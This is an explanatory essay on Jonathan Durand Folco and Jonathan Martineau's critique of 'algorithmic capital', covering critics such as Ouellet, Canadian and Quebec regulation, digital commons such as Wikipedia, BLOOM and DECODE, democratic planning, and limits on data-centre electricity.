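# Jonathan Durand Folco's proposals for resisting algorithmic capital

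## What algorithmic capital is and the ways out of it

Jonathan Durand Folco teaches social innovation at Université Saint-Paul in Ottawa and writes about democracy, capitalism and the self-government of cities. Jonathan Martineau teaches at Concordia University in Montreal and works on time and technology under capitalism. Together they wrote *Le capital algorithmique*, a book of nearly 500 pages published in 2023 by the Quebec publisher Écosociété. Each of its twenty chapters has a thesis as its title. They treat artificial intelligence as one part of a larger change in capitalism, and in the closing chapters they ask how a society could leave that kind of capitalism behind.

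David Broder translated the book into English as *Algorithmic Capital* (Verso, 2026). American and Australian booksellers list it for 22 September, and a German bookseller lists it for 13 October. An earlier listing gave 23 June, so the publisher seems to have delayed it by about three months.

### Data, the crash and a wider idea of capitalism

"Algorithmic capital" is the authors' name for the stage of capitalism that followed the financial crisis of 2007-08, in which firms make their profits by extracting data and deploying algorithms. (Strictly, they keep "algorithmic capitalism" for the whole society and "algorithmic capital" for the relation at its core. The distinction rarely matters for the remedies.)

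In an interview with Berthier (2024), *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie*, Durand Folco explained that a firm can turn data into revenue, for instance by selling advertisers a view of people's habits, and can also use them to train AI systems. Martineau and Durand Folco (2023), in *The AI Fix?*, give the example of a smart bed, the Sleep Number 360, which tracks the sleeper's heart rate, movement and breathing and records the sounds in the room. A bed used to be a single sale, but this one keeps producing valuable data every night afterwards, and they note that insurers are especially keen on such health data. Google pioneered this model in the early 2000s, and it has since spread to farming, finance, industry and retail.

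Two developments explain why 2007-08 was the turning point. Cloud computing, smart devices and machine learning had made mass data collection profitable, and the crash had badly damaged the finance-led growth of the previous decades. Investors moved money out of financial products and into technology. Central banks encouraged this shift with quantitative easing, the large-scale buying of bonds to lower interest rates, which led investors to look for better returns elsewhere. Over the following decade the technology giants overtook banks and oil companies in market value. Martineau and Durand Folco call the recovery a "technological fix" for an exhausted model of growth. The sequence is broadly right, but finance also funded the technology firms' rise, so the relationship between the two remains an open question.

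Martineau and Durand Folco take their wider frame from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who describes capitalism as an "institutionalized social order", meaning that it organises a whole society and not only its economy. Production for profit depends on three spheres outside it: nature, political power, and the care work that raises, feeds and nurses people, which Fraser calls social reproduction. Capital draws on all three and tends to wear them out. Martineau and Durand Folco add technology, which Fraser leaves out, because no form of capitalism could run without machines and means of transport and communication.

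Fraser's account of capitalism explains why the remedies are so wide-ranging. She sees capitalism as involving households, mines and parliaments as well as firms and markets, so a remedy has to address all of them.

### From the diagnosis to a remedy

The authors' reasoning comes down to a short argument:

1. The harms of AI come mostly from the capitalist relation around it, and not from AI as such.
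2. That relation rests on private ownership of data, algorithms and infrastructure, and on competition for profit.
3. Ethical guidelines leave ownership and competition where they are.
4. So guidelines cannot remove the harms, and a remedy has to change who owns the technology and who decides what it is for.

The first premise closely follows the book's wording. In *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes*, Ouellet (2024) quotes a passage from page 37 that says the problem is "not AI in itself" but the capitalist social relation that envelops it and determines "a good part of its trajectory". For the second premise, Durand Folco (2022) writes in *Bienvenue au royaume du capital algorithmique* that any transition to a postcapitalist society must take on the ownership of the algorithmic means of production, and even the market.

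The third premise concerns the "ethical mirage", the authors' term for the belief that society can make AI good by surrounding it with principles for its proper use. Durand Folco's 2022 essay describes this belief in practice. When critics point out that an algorithm discriminates, the company hires ethicists and recruits activists to work alongside its engineers, and declarations on responsible AI multiply. He calls these declarations virtuous but without practical effect. They are a mirage because they look like a way out but leave the business unchanged.

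Durand Folco and Martineau give a fitting example in a printed debate, Martin, Mussi and colleagues' *ChatGPT* (2024), though they do not use the label there. They recall that OpenAI kept sexist, racist and violent language out of its chatbot by hiring a contractor, Sama, whose Kenyan workers labelled large quantities of disturbing text for less than two dollars an hour. Several of the workers later suffered post-traumatic stress. Someone checking the chatbot's output against a code of ethics would have recorded an improvement. Durand Folco and Martineau advise questioning the relations of exploitation that such tools reproduce, instead of judging the tools in isolation.

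The argument is strong against voluntary declarations but weaker against binding law, since a statute can forbid a practice without changing who owns the firm. Durand Folco partly concedes this when he calls the European Union's data protection laws an interesting advance that still stays within a capitalism regulated by the state. That limit is a reason to want more than regulation, but it doesn't prove that regulation fails.

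Premise 1 is also limited to "a good part", and some of the authors' own cases come from public bodies. In one that Martineau described to Berthier, police forces feed past arrests into prediction software, the software sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and the officers find more crime there because that is where they are looking. This loop doesn't depend on profit, so it would continue even if the software were publicly owned. The conclusion must therefore include democratic control over use as well as a change of owner. Durand Folco calls for this in the same interview, saying that public debate should settle where AI belongs.

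A reader with more faith in markets will reject the argument at an earlier step. In *Jonathan Durand Folco et Jonathan Martineau, Le capital algorithmique*, a generally respectful two-page review for an industrial relations journal, Vultur (2023) holds that spontaneous adjustments push the market economy to improve and regulate itself. If so, competition is part of the solution and premise 2 misidentifies the cause of the problem. Vultur states this as a conviction and offers no evidence from the technology sector.

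### Reform, revolution and exit

Durand Folco and Martineau say they explore "reform, revolution, and exit strategies". In their summary of the book they go on to list socialist planning, democratic control over the development of technology and deliberate restraint in its use, but they do not say which strategy each belongs to. Durand Folco's 2022 essay gives more concrete examples but sorts them into reforms "from above" and resistance "from below", so they match the three strategies only approximately.

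Reform changes the rules for technology companies but keeps capitalism in place, as with the antitrust campaigns in Europe and the United States to break up the internet giants. Revolution replaces private ownership and the market as the basis of the economy, for example with democratic planning, in which people decide together what the economy produces and invests in. Exit means building and using alternatives without waiting for the state. Wikipedia, a digital commons that its community runs, is a familiar example.

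Some proposals fit more than one approach. Vultur reports that the authors want Quebec to nationalise Vidéotron and Bell, two telecommunications companies. An elected government could do that by ordinary legislation, which makes it a reform in method, but the transfer of ownership is closer to revolution. The authors would probably accept this overlap, since Durand Folco argues that the approaches depend on each other. Alternatives from below stay small while the tech giants hold most of the users and buy up successful rivals, and reforms from above do not by themselves lead out of capitalism.

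All of this requires people willing to do it, a need the book's nineteenth thesis addresses through virtue ethics. This tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, focuses on the qualities of character people should cultivate rather than on which rules to follow or which outcomes to seek. Durand Folco and Martineau develop a critical version of it whose stated purpose is collective resistance and emancipation.

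The virtue is collective because restraint works better when people practise it together. Durand Folco's essay describes a person who keeps thinking of leaving Facebook. Leaving alone would mean losing touch with friends, and it would barely affect the company. If a whole circle of friends or a union local moves together, each person loses touch with fewer people and the alternative gains the users it lacked. People also pick up shared habits of this kind in groups, which is presumably why the authors, by Ouellet's account, look for the foundations of their ethics among activists. This fits how Durand Folco describes technological sobriety, the deliberate limiting of digital technology, to Berthier, as a principle of self-limitation that people put into practice together.

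Ouellet finds the virtue ethics very abstract and thinks it credits activists with a monopoly on virtue. This criticism draws on the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who argued that the fashion for ethics hides the deeper loss of the common meanings that let a society act politically at all. Ouellet thinks the authors should have started from the norms each society already has and asked what protective institutions it could build on them. The criticism has some force, because institutions reach people who have never been near a movement, and habits learned in a movement do not. But someone has to fight for those institutions first, and the virtue ethics has more to offer there than Ouellet allows.

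### Ouellet's objection: an old regime with a new asset

Maxime Ouellet teaches in the media school of the Université du Québec à Montréal and has written his own critical theory of digital capitalism. His seventeen-page study of *Le capital algorithmique* in the journal *Philosophiques* is the most thorough criticism the book has had from the left. He argues that its authors lack a critical theory of technology and end up treating technology as neutral, that they mistake something old for something new, and that their philosophy is thin. The complaint about novelty bears most directly on the book's diagnosis.

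Ouellet's account begins in the early 1900s, when the economist Thorstein Veblen saw that large corporations were making money in a new way, by capitalising on future income. Investors pay for a claim on what a company will earn later, and that claim rests on intangible assets such as patents, trademarks, mergers and understandings with governments. After the Second World War, the same corporations needed buyers for everything they could produce, and their marketing departments developed methods of watching consumers. Today's profiling tools descend from those methods.

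Changes in the law also contributed. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act opened publicly funded research to commercial patenting, and looser rules allowed pension funds to invest in firms that had no revenue but many intangible assets. Ouellet reports that intangibles account for 95% of the value of the five largest listed corporations (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft), a figure taken from a 2022 chapter by Dick Bryan, Michael Rafferty and Duncan Wigan.

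The argument then relies on a Marxist distinction between creating value and appropriating it. In Marx's theory wage labour creates value, and the value of a commodity depends on the labour time needed to reproduce it. Copying a dataset or a program takes almost no time, so neither has exchange value of its own, and people who post on Facebook are not unpaid workers producing value for the company, as Durand Folco and Martineau suggest. The company controls access, and by charging for cloud services, software and user profiles it collects a rent, which is value that workers elsewhere have produced, many of them at badly paid subcontractors.

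The theory the authors draw on also counts against them here. They take the idea of a "regime of accumulation" from regulation theory, a French school of economics that divides capitalism into periods by the institutions that stabilise it. Ouellet quotes members of that school, Mathieu Montalban and colleagues, who studied platforms and concluded that they developed within the financialised regime and depend on it. Ouellet argues that there is continuity in ideas as well. Friedrich Hayek, the main theorist of neoliberalism, already described the market as a mechanism for processing information, so rule by algorithm fulfils neoliberalism rather than replacing it. Talk of a new AI era is also partly what the financial community says to keep investors hopeful, and the authors treat it as fact when they announce a new stage of capitalism.

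No reply by Durand Folco and Martineau to the study is known. Both sides appeared in the 2024 issue on artificial intelligence of *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme*, a left-wing Quebec journal. Durand Folco and Martineau's earlier work answers some of the objection. *The AI Fix?* says that the crash "did not put an end to financialization". In an article on labour, *Les quatre moments du travail à l'ère du capital algorithmique*, Martineau and Durand Folco (2023) grant that rent is a very important part of how platforms make money, but criticize theories of rent for playing down production and exploitation. However, *The AI Fix?* also describes an algorithmic logic "gradually replacing the logic of financial accumulation", which is the claim Ouellet denies.

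Ouellet has the stronger argument on that claim, but the 95% figure proves less than it appears to, because data and algorithms are also intangible assets. A company that relied entirely on data extraction, as the authors describe, would show the same high share of intangible assets as one that relied on patents. Ouellet also concedes that data became a new source of financial value after 2008, which is close to the authors' dating. They still disagree about whether a new asset makes a new regime.

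The way the AI boom is funded shows that finance is still in charge of a good deal. An article in New Left Review describes suppliers and customers funding one another. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia planned to put $100 billion into OpenAI, which buys its products. Meta arranged for a joint venture with the private capital firm Blue Owl to own its $30 billion data centre in Louisiana. These deals also show how much concrete and machinery the business now needs, which is hard to reconcile with a picture of firms that depend almost wholly on intangible assets.

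### What the objection would change

Ouellet offers no programme, and the objection changes the authors' list of targets but not the core of their argument. A code of ethics doesn't change who owns a patent any more than it changes who owns a data centre.

Finance would rank near the top. The authors' break-up of the giants would produce smaller companies with the same shareholders demanding the same returns, so a government would also have to intervene in investment, for instance through pension fund rules or public control of credit. Intellectual property would come next. If the giants profit by restricting access to knowledge that society produced in common, then keeping publicly funded research out of private patents, or forcing firms to license what they hold, targets the source of their income. Data protection would rank lower, because it restricts one asset and doesn't affect the rents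 from cloud services and software.

The difference is clearest in the plan to nationalise Vidéotron and Bell, which would give Quebec their cables and antennas and some say over prices and access. But US companies would still own the patents, software and user profiles, which, according to Ouellet, are where the money is.

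## Regulation and digital commons

The most drastic government measure Durand Folco and Martineau propose is nationalising Vidéotron and Bell. The other rules they favour would mostly leave companies in private hands but limit which decisions they may automate, what data they may collect and how large they may grow. Durand Folco wants these rules partly because they would make room for digital commons, meaning software, knowledge and online services that their users govern.

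### Red lines, data law and break-ups

Durand Folco's most precise proposal is to limit automated decisions by drawing "red lines" around those that humans must keep making. He gave Berthier the example of parole in the United States, where some authorities have tried software that uses a prisoner's past behaviour and social background to estimate the risk of release. Black prisoners got less access to parole because the software was trained on the records of an unjust system. He sees the same danger in automating decisions about bank loans, welfare benefits, university places and visas.

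Durand Folco judges automated decisions by how much they affect somebody's life and whether anyone can explain how the software reached them. An opaque parole score fails both tests. The tests conflict when a program works out a housing benefit from a short published formula, because the effect on the claimant is large but the reasoning is plain. Durand Folco first suggests that software could take decisions with clear criteria, then reserves high-impact decisions for people. The stricter reading seems closer to what he wants. Even then, a ban on automating these decisions would achieve little if the official responsible approves whatever the screen shows, which he thinks already happens. The official would need the time and authority to disagree.

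Data protection law covers the data that platforms use as raw material. In his 2022 essay, Durand Folco complains that platforms take this data for free and mostly without people's consent. He wants antitrust law to limit the domination of the largest firms so that a free and democratic digital world can emerge.

In the interview with Berthier, Durand Folco also discusses Canada's Online News Act, a measure close to a tax. Passed in 2023, it was meant to move some of the platforms' revenue to news organisations. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and people began sharing articles as screenshots and pasted text. Durand Folco concludes that the country is completely at the mercy of certain companies, even when it tries to regulate them.

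Google also threatened to drop news, but then agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year. It probably did so because its search engine would be much worse without news, while Facebook can do without it. The episode therefore supports a narrower claim than Durand Folco's, namely that a company can defeat a rule when withdrawing the service costs it less than complying.

Durand Folco and Martineau (2024), in *Understanding a new age of algorithmic capital*, give two more reasons to doubt that regulation will be enough. First, a few giant companies have a great deal of lobbying power. Second, as algorithms spread through public administration and the courts, the state comes to share capital's interest in accumulating algorithmic power. For example, a government whose police rely on prediction software is poorly placed to regulate it. The second reason is more worrying because limits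 on lobbying would not fix it.

### What Canadian law does

In June 2022, Canada's federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a proposed general law on AI, as part of Bill C-27. It would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, including biased results, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue for the worst offences. But the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" largely to later regulations and did not cover federal departments. It lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued.

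The bill would not have satisfied Durand Folco even if it had passed. It had no list of forbidden uses and would have left ownership unchanged. Because it exempted government, it also would not have covered many of the decisions about benefits and visas that worry him.

After the 2025 election, the political mood moved further away from Durand Folco's proposals. In June, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for artificial intelligence, said the country had put too much weight on warnings and regulation. The same month, after President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, the government dropped it the day before the first payments were due. The tax was a 3% levy on large technology firms' revenue from Canadian users. The pressure came from a foreign government acting in its companies' interest, which fits Durand Folco's point about state and capital well.

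Some lesser-known rules come closer to what Durand Folco asks for. Since September 2023, Quebec's privacy law has required organisations to tell people when they make a fully automated decision about them. People can ask for the main reasons and put their case to an employee who can review the decision, but the law doesn't forbid the automation.

The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, goes further for the departments it covers. They must rate the likely impact of an automated system on a four-level scale, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels. This requirement is very close to one of Durand Folco's red lines. However, the directive binds only the federal administration, not banks or insurers, and it has the rubber-stamp problem he describes.

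### What counts as a digital commons

Long before computers, villagers who shared a pasture as a commons had to agree on how many animals each of them could graze, or the grass would run out. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that such sharing tends to end in ruin. Masutti (2024) recounts in *Communs numériques et souveraineté* how the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed from field studies that it often doesn't, because users can make rules that preserve the resource without a state regulator.

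A commons consists of a resource, a community that uses and maintains it, and the rules that community makes. In a digital commons, the resource is software, data, knowledge or online infrastructure. On Wikipedia, for example, the articles are the resource, the volunteer editors are the community, and the editors have written most of the rules on sources, deletions and disputes.

Without a group of users who govern it, a shared resource is open access rather than a commons. Anyone may download the scan of a nineteenth-century novel, for example, but no group of readers decides anything about it. Under state ownership, the resource has rules, but officials make them. This matters for Durand Folco's proposals because a nationalised Bell would not be a commons unless its users got a real say in running it.

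Russia is a warning because replacing American companies with national ones gave Russians no more control over the internet. In their introduction to a journal issue on resistance to platforms, *Capitalisme de plateforme*, Bonduel, Brancaccio and Yasaei (2025) summarise a study by Ilya Kiriya of how the country built up its own services, including VK and Yandex, in the name of digital sovereignty. These platforms still rely on advertising and data, and their owners are close to the Kremlin.

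A platform cooperative is a business that its members own. CoopCycle links bicycle couriers' cooperatives, and *Reconstruire les frontières du travail dans l'économie de plateformes* (Srnec, Aufrère and Acosta Alvarado, 2025) describes how it gives workers a share in decisions and ownership, which the customers who order meals don't have. A platform cooperative can still overlap with a commons. CoopCycle's cooperatives share their software under a licence that reserves commercial use for cooperatives, so the code is close to a commons, although the deliveries are still a commercial service.

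### A model that anyone can download

AI companies sometimes release a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. Meta did this with its Llama models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model, adapt it and share the adapted version, and many people have. This looks like a commons, with a resource and arguably a community.

It lacks the third part. Meta wrote the licence, which requires the very largest companies to ask for permission. Meta also chose the training data, which it has not published, and it decides whether there will be another version. Users have no say in later versions, but those who dislike Meta's choices can take their copy and modify it themselves. With ordinary free software, being able to leave gives users some influence, because a group of programmers can carry on developing the code. But Meta's largest model of 2024 took around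 30 million hours of computing on specialised chips, and no group of users could afford to train its successor.

A downloadable model is therefore open access with a licence attached. It can still help a city or a cooperative that wants to run AI without sending its data to a supplier, but it doesn't give them the collective control that Durand Folco seeks.

BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, came closer to being a commons. More than a thousand researchers volunteered to build it through an open project called BigScience. They debated which languages and texts to include, agreed on an ethical charter and trained the model on a French public supercomputer. The community did make rules about the resource, but it depended on the company Hugging Face to organise the project and on the French state for computing time, and the collaboration wound down after the release. A commons needs a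 way to renew its resource, which is very expensive for large models.

### What commons can do

In *Dépasser le capitalisme algorithmique par les communs ?*, an essay for *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme*, Durand Folco (2024) asks whether commons can take society beyond algorithmic capitalism. The subtitle points towards a "degrowth and technosober communism", so commons are part of a programme that also includes producing and computing less. He gives his reasoning about what commons can and cannot do by themselves in his 2022 essay and the interview with Berthier.

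Commons show that people can produce useful things without a company in charge. The 2022 essay treats production among equals, on the model of Wikipedia or the old file-sharing network Napster, as a possible replacement for part of the market. Durand Folco speaks to Berthier of taking technology back through commons and democratically controlled infrastructure, at small or large scale. Samuel Cossette, who reviewed the book for *Labour / Le Travail*, likewise reads its last three theses as a call for people to take collective control of algorithms and remove the harm without giving up algorithms altogether.

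The tech giants make it hard for alternatives to grow by holding on to users and buying up rivals, as Facebook did with WhatsApp in 2014 and Microsoft with LinkedIn in 2016. Durand Folco adds that an alternative with few users collects less data, so its algorithms are worse and its design less attractive, and it never earns the money to catch up.

Buyouts pose little danger to digital commons. WhatsApp and LinkedIn could be bought because they were ordinary companies whose investors were glad to sell. Wikipedia belongs to a foundation and has no shares, so Google could not buy it in this way.

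Lack of money is a handicap for a digital commons, but not always a decisive one. In the journal issue that Bonduel and colleagues introduce, Bonduel and Yasaei use observation, interviews and questionnaires to compare the two largest chess sites. Chess.com is a business, while Lichess is a digital commons that is free to use and funded by donations. They found that Lichess, which millions of people use daily, offers a service of equal quality with far less money.

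However, chess is a favourable case for a digital commons, because the rules are fixed and a player can use any opponent of about the same strength. Somebody leaving Facebook needs particular people to leave as well. Commons probably do best where users don't need particular people to take part, as with chess or an encyclopedia, and worst where people mainly want to reach their friends or customers.

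Requiring large platforms to connect with outside services may help digital commons more than breaking the platforms up. If Facebook were split from Instagram, each would keep its users, whereas a duty to connect would let people leave without losing contact with their friends. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already imposes such a duty on the largest messaging services. By Durand Folco's standard, a law of this kind stays within regulated capitalism.

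### DECODE in Barcelona

Durand Folco's essay cites Barcelona as a model for its policy of "technological sovereignty", by which the city meant democratic control of its own computing, resistance to Airbnb and Uber, and support for businesses built on digital commons. DECODE, a European research project that the city led from 2017 to 2019, grew out of that policy and is a good test of it, though the essay doesn't discuss it. The European Union paid about €5 million, and fourteen organisations took part. They aimed to let residents pool data for public purposes without handing it to a platform or to the city.

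In one of the Barcelona pilots, residents installed sensors at home to measure conditions such as noise and air pollution. The software encrypted the readings before storing them. Participants met in workshops to discuss what the data were for, then used an app to choose what to share, with whom and in how much detail. For example, a resident could give neighbours exact readings and give the city only an average. In another pilot, people signed petitions on Decidim, the city's online participation platform. The app proved that signatories were entitled to sign without revealing their identity, and they could choose to add their age or district.

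The participants therefore controlled their own data and had some influence over the rules for sharing. The consortium and its funder controlled the budget, the choice of software and the timetable. By the three-part definition, DECODE had a resource and the beginnings of a community, but the rules that decided whether it would survive came from outside that community.

DECODE's pilots ended with the grant, leaving residents without a working data commons. The code lasted longer because the partners had published it under free licences. Dyne.org, an Amsterdam foundation of free-software developers, continued to maintain Zenroom, the project's encryption tool. Decidim, which predated DECODE and had its own community, also continued, and other cities and organisations use it.

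Researchers at University College London, one of the partners, had worked on the cryptography and founded a start-up, Chainspace, based on related research. In early 2019 Facebook hired most of Chainspace's team for its own blockchain project. Anyone can still use the published code, but a commons also depends on people who understand it, and Facebook could offer those people more than a three-year grant could.

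### When platforms live off the commons

Bonduel and colleagues generalise from this kind of episode, arguing that platforms serve, among other things, to domesticate digital commons by adopting their openness and converting it into economic and technical dependence. Capitalism has long reorganised itself around the movements that resist it, so an alternative to capitalism can end up providing new material for it.

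Android is the clearest example. Masutti points out that Google built it on Linux, the free core of an operating system, and much other free software, then tied its users to Google's services. Masutti answers the usual objection, that Linux lost nothing when Google copied it because code doesn't wear out like a pasture, by pointing to the people who maintain the software, who do wear out. Volunteers or small firms do much of the work of fixing bugs and adapting the program to new uses, while others take the profit.

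Governments can be just as careless. The French state built Tchap, a secure messaging service for its officials announced in 2018, on the open Matrix protocol and server software from the company Element. It hired Element for support and the features it needed. Masutti acknowledges that French officials who worked on Tchap contributed a lot of code, often from their personal accounts. But this contract, like many other public contracts across Europe, covered what the customer had ordered and not the maintenance of the underlying protocol.

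At the end of 2023, Element moved its software to a "copyleft" licence. Anyone who offers a modified version, even just as an online service, now has to publish the changes on the same terms, though companies can pay for an exception. The previous licence let anyone modify the software and keep the changes private.

This is the best practical answer to the objection, and courts sometimes enforce it. In February 2024 the Paris court of appeal ruled against the telecommunications company Orange for using Lasso, a free program by the cooperative Entr'Ouvert, in breach of its licence. Masutti notes that such judgments are very rare, and a small cooperative needs a lot of patience to get one. Copyleft also covers only copies and modified versions, and a company that trains an AI model on Wikipedia will argue that the model is neither.

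Licences can require a company to return code, but not to pay for maintenance it doesn't need. To fund that maintenance, Bonduel and colleagues look to hybrids of public institutions and commons, in which the state supplies money and infrastructure and the community keeps some control. This resembles Durand Folco's pairing of reforms from above with alternatives from below. The arrangement goes wrong when the state behaves as an ordinary customer, as it did with Tchap. A French advisory body proposed "public-commons partnerships" in 2023, and Masutti responded by asking who would speak for the free code: its developers, its users or the officials who ordered it.

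## Democratic planning and limits on computation

A commons can run an encyclopedia or a chess site, but a society also has to decide how many trains to build and which industries get electricity. Capitalism leaves most of these choices to firms. Martineau and Durand Folco want people to make them collectively, and they title their last thesis "We Need Technosober Democratic Planning". By "technosober", they mean that society should also use less digital technology. The two aims seem to conflict, because the usual modern argument for planning is that computers have finally made it possible.

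### What a planner would need to know

In 1922 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialism was bound to fail, because planners without market prices could not tell which way of making something wasted the least. From the late 1930s Friedrich Hayek took the argument further, describing prices as a way of passing on knowledge that no single person has. In his best-known example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

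Some of this knowledge is merely dispersed. A warehouse manager knows what is on the shelves, and planners could collect such facts from every warehouse. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully explain it. A mechanic, for example, may hear that an engine is about to fail but be unable to explain fully how he can tell. As Ouellet recounts, Hayek thought that planners could never obtain tacit knowledge, and that trying to plan a whole society would end in totalitarianism.

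The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell published a detailed reply in 1993. Patrice Grevet, in *Critique des verticalismes numériques et pistes pour une alternative*, explains how their system would work. Workers earn certificates for the hours they put in and spend them on consumer goods. Their purchases tell the planners what people want, while political decisions settle the needs of schools and hospitals. The planners then work out what each product costs in hours of labour:

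v_j = l_j + Σ_i a_ij v_i

Here v_j is the total labour in one unit of product j, l_j is the labour of the people who make it, and a_ij is the quantity of input i that they use up. If a loaf takes six minutes of a baker's time, flour that took three minutes of labour to produce and electricity that took one, its total labour is ten minutes. But the mill uses electricity too, and the power station uses machines, so the planners have to solve the equations for all products together. They can start with direct labour alone and repeat the calculation until the figures barely change.

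France's national statisticians publish a table of this kind, with values in money, that covers 38 products at its most detailed. Cockshott and Cottrell want one that covers millions. They think computers can handle it because most cells would be empty (chocolate isn't used to build aeroplanes, for example) and most firms already keep the cost figures in spreadsheets.

Planning on this scale also has a precedent inside capitalism. Contretemps' *De la planification capitaliste à la planification socialiste ?* describes large companies that plan production across many countries behind what look like ordinary market exchanges. Evgeny Morozov reports in *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* that some admirers of capitalism expect data to replace prices as the economy's main organising principle.

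All this is a good answer to the problem of dispersed knowledge and a partial answer to the problem of tacit knowledge, since software can learn some skills from records of what skilled people do. It doesn't help much with products that nobody has tried yet, because there are no sales data for them. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering things. Large companies also use market prices for what they buy when they plan, so their success doesn't prove that an economy could do without market prices.

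### How much the authors would plan

Durand Folco and Martineau say they return to this debate with the "potentialities and limits" of algorithmic planning in mind. Vultur reports that they think AI tools could direct people's efforts more effectively and let society deliberately share out the results, in a "digital socialism". Their criticism of biased algorithms suggests one limit, since planning software could also be biased. Another limit is that no program can settle whether a town needs a clinic more than a bus line.

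Another limit goes back to Durand Folco's 2015 essay *Décroissance, écosocialisme et articulation stratégique*, in *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme*. He wanted "a certain degree" of democratic planning, enough to turn production away from climate catastrophe quickly. The state would plan for basic needs, and a large part of production would belong to cooperatives and other non-capitalist enterprises. Freedom of enterprise would never disappear completely. He took this division from the philosopher André Gorz, who distinguished between necessary work that society organises as a whole, voluntary local work, and what people do for themselves.

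This modest version avoids much of Hayek's objection, because the need for water and heating is steady and well recorded, and people outside the plan can keep trying new things. But the sectors would still compete for the same steel and electricity, and Durand Folco doesn't explain whether prices or quotas would allocate them.

### Mines, data centres and the climate

Durand Folco and Martineau describe algorithmic capital as an extractive industry that takes metals as well as data. They draw on Kate Crawford's work on the material side of AI and Andreas Malm's work on capitalism and fossil fuels. The industry's "cloud" consists of devices, servers, cables and communication towers, all of which need electricity. Durand Folco has since pointed to Stargate, OpenAI and Oracle's $500 billion project to build industrial infrastructure for AI.

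The authors doubt that AI will offset this harm by solving environmental problems, and they expect algorithms to speed up the ecological crisis. Two common replies are "green IT", which means making the equipment itself cleaner, and "IT for green", which means using it to cut pollution elsewhere. Flipo (2022), in *L'enjeu de la sobriété numérique*, distinguishes both from sobriety.

More efficient equipment has rarely reduced total energy use. Nowakowski (2025) compares IBM's Blue Gene, the best supercomputer of 2004, with a recent Nvidia graphics card. Blue Gene drew 216,000 watts to perform 36 trillion operations a second, while the card draws 575 watts to perform about 105 trillion, roughly a thousand times as much computing per watt. Yet the International Energy Agency found that data centres' electricity use had grown by around 12% a year since 2017. Economists call this the Jevons paradox,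 after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

The second reply is stronger. The agency estimated in 2025 that existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035 if industries adopted them widely. That is much more than data centres emit, though far less than the cut needed to address climate change, and the agency saw no momentum towards such adoption. So the authors are right that algorithms won't save the climate, but whether algorithms make things worse depends on which ones people use. Software that balances a power grid has very different effects from software that places advertisements, which is a reason to choose between them.

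### From degrowth to technological sobriety

The 2015 essay hardly mentions digital technology, but it contains most of the later programme. In it, Durand Folco tried to reconcile supporters of degrowth with ecosocialists. Supporters of degrowth wanted a planned and fair reduction of production and consumption, and they put their hopes in local experiments such as community gardens and repair workshops. They suspected Marxists of wanting to keep the same factories under new management. Ecosocialists wanted to win state power and bring the economy under public control within ecological limits, and they thought small alternatives left capitalism in place.

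Durand Folco treated ecosocialism and degrowth as phases of one process, with ecosocialism as the transition and degrowth as the destination, much as socialism comes before communism in Marxist theory. He added that the order could be reversed, and that towns might begin before the state did. People would decide democratically "what must grow and shrink".

Durand Folco's 2024 essay on commons proposes a "technosober communism" that keeps that goal and adds a limit on technology. In the interview with Berthier, he says a technosober society would build less infrastructure, make do with the technology it has instead of constantly upgrading, and stop using digital tools where they are not essential. He says this position is not anti-technology, because even a postcapitalist world would need computers and AI for particular purposes.

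The book pairs sobriety with scenarios of "energy descent", a term popularised by the Australian permaculture designer David Holmgren for a long decline in the energy a society can use. Such a decline may come by choice or through shortages. If the market allocates energy during a shortage, data centres can usually outbid households, so the poorest would lose heating before data centres lost power. Durand Folco had already rejected "excessive and imposed" frugality in 2015, and he proposes planning as a way to avoid it.

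Personal restraint would not go far enough either. In *Quelle gouvernance pour un numérique sobre ?*, Deruelle and Metzger (2024) object to general appeals to individual sobriety because individual uses make up only a small part of the digital footprint. Even a person who wants to keep an old phone depends on its maker to keep supplying security updates, so in this case a law requiring updates would do more than personal restraint.

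### What a limit would mean in electricity

The International Energy Agency reported in April 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption, and it expected them to use about 945 by 2030. One way to read Durand Folco's advice to make do with existing technology is to hold data centres at their 2024 level. That would mean forgoing about 530 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, which is more electricity than France uses annually.

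Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they can use a large share of a single country's. In Ireland, they took 22% of metered electricity in 2024. Nowakowski puts their consumption in France at about 12 terawatt-hours today and up to about 45 in 2035 if the investments announced at the Paris AI summit go ahead. The 2035 figure would be a tenth of France's present electricity consumption.

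A cap on electricity would not cap computation, because if chips keep improving, a data centre with a fixed supply can do more every year, including more surveillance. A limit on energy and materials would serve the authors' ecological aims, but their political aims also require a decision about how computation is used.

Quebec already rations large blocks of power, a policy that is not part of Durand Folco's programme but is a good test of it. Until February 2023, Hydro-Québec, the public utility, had to supply customers who asked for up to 50 megawatts. The legislature then lowered the threshold to five megawatts and gave the energy minister the decision on larger requests. The minister has to weigh grid capacity, the benefits to Quebec's economy, and the social and environmental effects.

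In November 2023 the minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, divided 956 megawatts among eleven industrial projects, a small fraction of what companies had requested. The largest block went to Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that filed for bankruptcy in 2025. Hayek would have objected to an official picking winners, but Volkswagen and Goldman Sachs had also backed Northvolt.

Quebec's rules show that a government can refuse electricity to an industry without nationalising it. They are not democratic planning in Durand Folco's sense, because a single minister decides and residents have no vote on the priorities. An elected assembly or a citizens' jury could set a total for computing and rank its uses, and the regulator would then apply the ranking.

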